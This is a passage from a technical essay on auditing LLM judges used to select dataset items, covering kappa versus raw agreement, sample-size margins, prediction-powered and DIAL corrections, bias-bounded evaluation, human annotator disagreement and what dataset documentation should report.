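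Kappa can't show that shared verdicts are right, though. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), taking the reference answers away from six judges raised their average agreement from 79.1% to 92.6%, and kappa from 0.419 to 0.559. The researchers attribute the rise to the prompt pushing the judges toward the same verdicts, not to real consensus. A second judge therefore can't replace the people in an audit.

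### Why 0.849 and 0.511 can describe the same judge

Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 with people on MT-Bench, but a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.511. They found gaps of 34 to 41 points between the two measures for all 21 judges and concluded that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. They attribute this to chance agreement, which is about one third when there are three possible answers.

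The arithmetic doesn't support this. With chance agreement at one third, an agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%, which would happen if people and the judge each gave one particular verdict about 80% of the time. Human verdicts on MT-Bench aren't that lopsided. Of the 1,199 that *DIAL* uses, 432 favour one response, 410 favour the other and 357 are ties.

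It is more likely that the two numbers cover different pairs. The paper's definition of raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie, but its description of kappa implies three possible answers, including a tie. The audit table above shows almost the same gap. Without the 50 pairs that people called ties, raw agreement is 124/150, or 83%, while kappa for all 200 pairs is 0.48.

Ties are common enough to account for the whole gap. If they make up 30% of the human verdicts, Gemini's 84.9% agreement on the rest amounts to about 60% of all pairs. If Gemini also declared a tie on 28% of the pairs that people tied, its agreement over all pairs would be 68%, chance agreement would be about 35%, and kappa would be 0.51. The tie rate is an assumption, but older results from MT-Bench fit this reconstruction well. There, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded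 and 66% when they were included. With chance agreement at one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49.

RewardBench offers another check because every pair has a preferred response. If chance agreement is one half, Gemini's raw agreement of 0.956 should give a kappa of 0.91, which is close to the reported 0.898. JudgeBench also has no ties, but its reported kappa is 0.841 rather than the expected 0.93, so another factor may be affecting it.

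On MT-Bench, Gemini usually picks the response that people prefer when they have a preference, but it is much worse at recognising when they have none. A builder should calculate raw agreement and kappa on the same pairs, and report the result without ties separately. For comparison, a judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) that chose between two labels had a raw agreement of 86.7% and a kappa of 0.71.

Norman and colleagues' protocol for validating a judge is sound even though their explanation of the gap isn't. They recommend that builders

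- report a chance-corrected measure such as kappa as the main figure,
- run every pair in both orders and report the position bias,
- repeat the judgements at least three times, with the randomness setting at zero and no stored answers,
- test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers,
- and check that position bias is below 0.10 before trusting a judge that repeats itself more than 95% of the time.

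They also warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice. An audit from March may not describe the judge a builder uses in December, so the builder needs to repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

### How precise a small audit is

If the judge agrees with people on a share p of n random pairs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a judge agrees with the reference on 80% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. With 200 pairs, a builder can detect a judge that is little better than guessing, but can't tell 80% from 83% when measuring two judges separately. Running both judges on the same pairs helps, because the builder can then look only at the pairs where they differ.

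The margin of error grows quickly for subsets. If only 20 of the 200 pairs involve a hidden mention of price, 80% agreement on those pairs has a margin of about 18 points either way, and the formula becomes unreliable with so few pairs. Arawjo's *evalstats*, a free program that picks suitable methods for small samples, gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Even if people check 200 winners and find none that breaks an essential constraint, the true rate of such failures could be as high as about 1.5%, or about 150 bad requests in a set of 10,000.

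### Correcting a judge with a few human comparisons

An audit can also correct what the judge reports about the whole set. Suppose the judge finds that 88% of 10,000 requests obey the ban on price. In a random sample of 200, it passes 180 and people pass 164, so it is too generous by 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

88% − 8% = 80%.

This is the basic idea of *prediction-powered inference*, which Arawjo adapts to small samples. It can be more precise than using the human labels alone. If the judge and the people disagree on 20 of the 200 requests, the corrected figure has a margin of 4.3 points, compared with 5.3 for the human sample alone. The gain disappears if the judge's verdicts poorly predict what people would decide.

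Without such a correction, more data can make things worse. Judging another 100,000 requests would make the uncorrected 88% look very precise while leaving the 8-point error in place. In Arawjo's simulations, for many numeric measures, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect", even though researchers often cite high agreement as a reason to skip the correction.

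Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having the judge rate everything and people rate a subsample, with more of their ratings where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. For the train requests, that would mean more human checks on realism than on price.

These methods correct an average, not individual choices. *DIAL*, published in September 2026, goes a step further and corrects a ranking. It combines many judges' comparisons, in both orders, with a small number from people. It uses the Bradley–Terry model with a position bonus from the discussion of position bias, but gives each judge its own strengths and its own bonus. The method sets the bonuses aside and extracts the pattern that the judges' strengths have in common, the consensus μ. It then assumes that human preferences follow that pattern:

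human strengths = c × μ.

Human comparisons are now needed only to estimate the number c, whereas ranking 20 chatbots from scratch would require estimating 19 numbers. If the assumption holds, the expected excess error in predicting human choices is about 19 times smaller for the same number of comparisons. In simulations with ten items and at most 200 human comparisons, estimating only c raised Kendall's tau with the true ranking from 0.75 to 0.98.

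But a single number can only stretch the consensus or turn it upside down. It can't move one item past another, so any bias that the judges share stays in the ranking. *DIAL* therefore has an adaptive version, which lets the human comparisons reshape the consensus as well. It minimises

error on human comparisons + λ × error on judges' comparisons,

and picks the weight λ that should best predict a human comparison left out of the calculation. When judges' data were scarce, this version kept improving as human comparisons were added, while the simpler one barely changed.

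The researchers tested the method with 21 judges and more than 410,000 judgements. On Chatbot Arena, human verdicts alone took 800 comparisons to give a usable ranking in every trial. *DIAL* gave good rankings with far fewer human comparisons. Above 800, its advantage was small, less than 0.07 in Kendall's tau.

A builder can't use *DIAL* to choose among four train requests, because its items are whole chatbots that were compared with each other on many prompts, while a train request is compared with only three others on one input. It could help the builder decide which of several generators writes the best requests, though with four generators there are only three numbers to estimate. It also drops ties and "both bad" verdicts, which made up 30% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, even though "both bad" is one of the most important answers for a builder.

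### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

A different approach needs no human labels. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee about a judge's scores, published in March 2026. The judge first scores a batch of texts. The method then makes changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting one response, and measures how far the scores typically move. Finally, it pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. If M(D) is the resulting set of scores and M(D′) is the set after such a change, the guarantee is

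Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ.

With τ at 0.5 and δ at 0.01, there is at most a 1% chance that an irrelevant change moves the scores by more than half a point. In tests with four judges, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The guarantee covers only the batch tested and the kinds of change that the researchers measured. It extends to an unknown bias only if that bias moves the scores no more than the measured ones do. It also assumes an accurate estimate of how much the scores typically move, and a small number of test changes may make that estimate too low. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate, and a judge that gave every text the same score would meet the guarantee.

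The method helps very little with choosing a winner. The main theorem requires the typical movement of a score to be less than τ × √(δ/2), which is 0.035 for the values above. If reformatting typically moves a score by 0.7, the method has to shrink all the scores to a twentieth of their original spread. Shrinking them equally doesn't change which candidate is highest, so a request that won because of its formatting still wins. The added noise can change the winner, but only at random, and the theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum. The guarantee is more useful for reporting scores without exaggerating small differences.

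### People disagree and have biases too

People can still be a useful standard for an audit when they disagree with each other. On MT-Bench, two people agreed on 81% of pairs without ties, while GPT-4 agreed with people on 85%, but this doesn't make GPT-4 a better judge than a person. If each person independently gives the majority's answer 89% of the time, two people agree on about 81% of pairs, and a perfect judge of the majority view would agree with one person on 89%, which is more than GPT-4 did.

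Human agreement varies widely between tasks, so the audit has to measure it. At least two people should judge some of the same pairs without seeing each other's answers. The table shows kappa from three experiments that did something similar.

| Experiment | Between people | Between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) | 0.395 | 0.405 to 0.469 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) | 0.54 | 0.52 |
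| *Judge's Verdict* (2025), GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.801 | 0.792 |

The researchers behind the first two experiments read the similar values as a sign that the labels are hard to apply, not that the judge is bad. This is only partly convincing, because in the second experiment the judge missed distinctions on which the experts agreed. It chose one of four labels, and where both experts had picked the same label, it matched them only 44.9% of the time. The figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four labels into two. The two kappas didn't reveal this problem, so a builder should always look separately at the pairs on which people agree.

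In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine human annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among the annotators couldn't explain the judges' errors.

People can also learn to agree. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a collection of rated summaries in which agreement between experts, measured by kappa, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. For a constraint such as the ban on price, the people in an audit can discuss their disagreements and settle on a rule. Realism may have no single right answer, so it matters whose taste the audit measures. Frequent train passengers are better judges of what a traveller would write than the engineers who built the assistant.

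Human biases don't cancel a judge's biases, but randomizing the order of candidates and hiding who wrote them reduces some biases. If people and the judge share a bias, such as a dislike of angry messages, high agreement between them will hide it. The builder can look for a shared bias by comparing how often annoyed requests appear among the candidates, the judge's winners and people's choices. If both people and the judge reject annoyed requests, the builder can fix this by including tone in the input's description, so that some inputs call for an annoyed traveller.

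### What the documentation should report

Someone who uses a dataset needs to know how its builder chose the contents. For the travel test, an entry could be as short as this:

> Models X and Y each wrote two requests for each of 10,000 inputs. Programs removed 31% of the requests for length or a missing date. This left 420 inputs with no requests, and the test excludes them; 300 of them had five or more constraints. The judge, Model Z (3 November version), compared the remaining requests in both orders, using the attached prompt. Ties went to a randomly chosen request that met every essential constraint. Model X wrote 55% of the winners. Two people compared 200 random pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 67% of the pairs (±6.5 points, kappa 0.48), and they agreed with each other on 72% (kappa 0.57).

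The entry shows that the test is somewhat easier than the original inputs, that it may slightly favour model X, and that the judge is less reliable than a person. The requests alone would not show any of this. If Z had been one of the generators, the entry would also need to include how often Z chose its own text.

The builder should also publish the rejected candidates and the individual verdicts. The data that Norman and colleagues plan to release are a good example. Each record contains the verdict, the judge's reasoning and its raw response, and identifies the judge, item, run and order of presentation. With the same records for a set of instructions, another researcher could recalculate the agreement figures, look for untested biases, or repeat the selection with a better judge.
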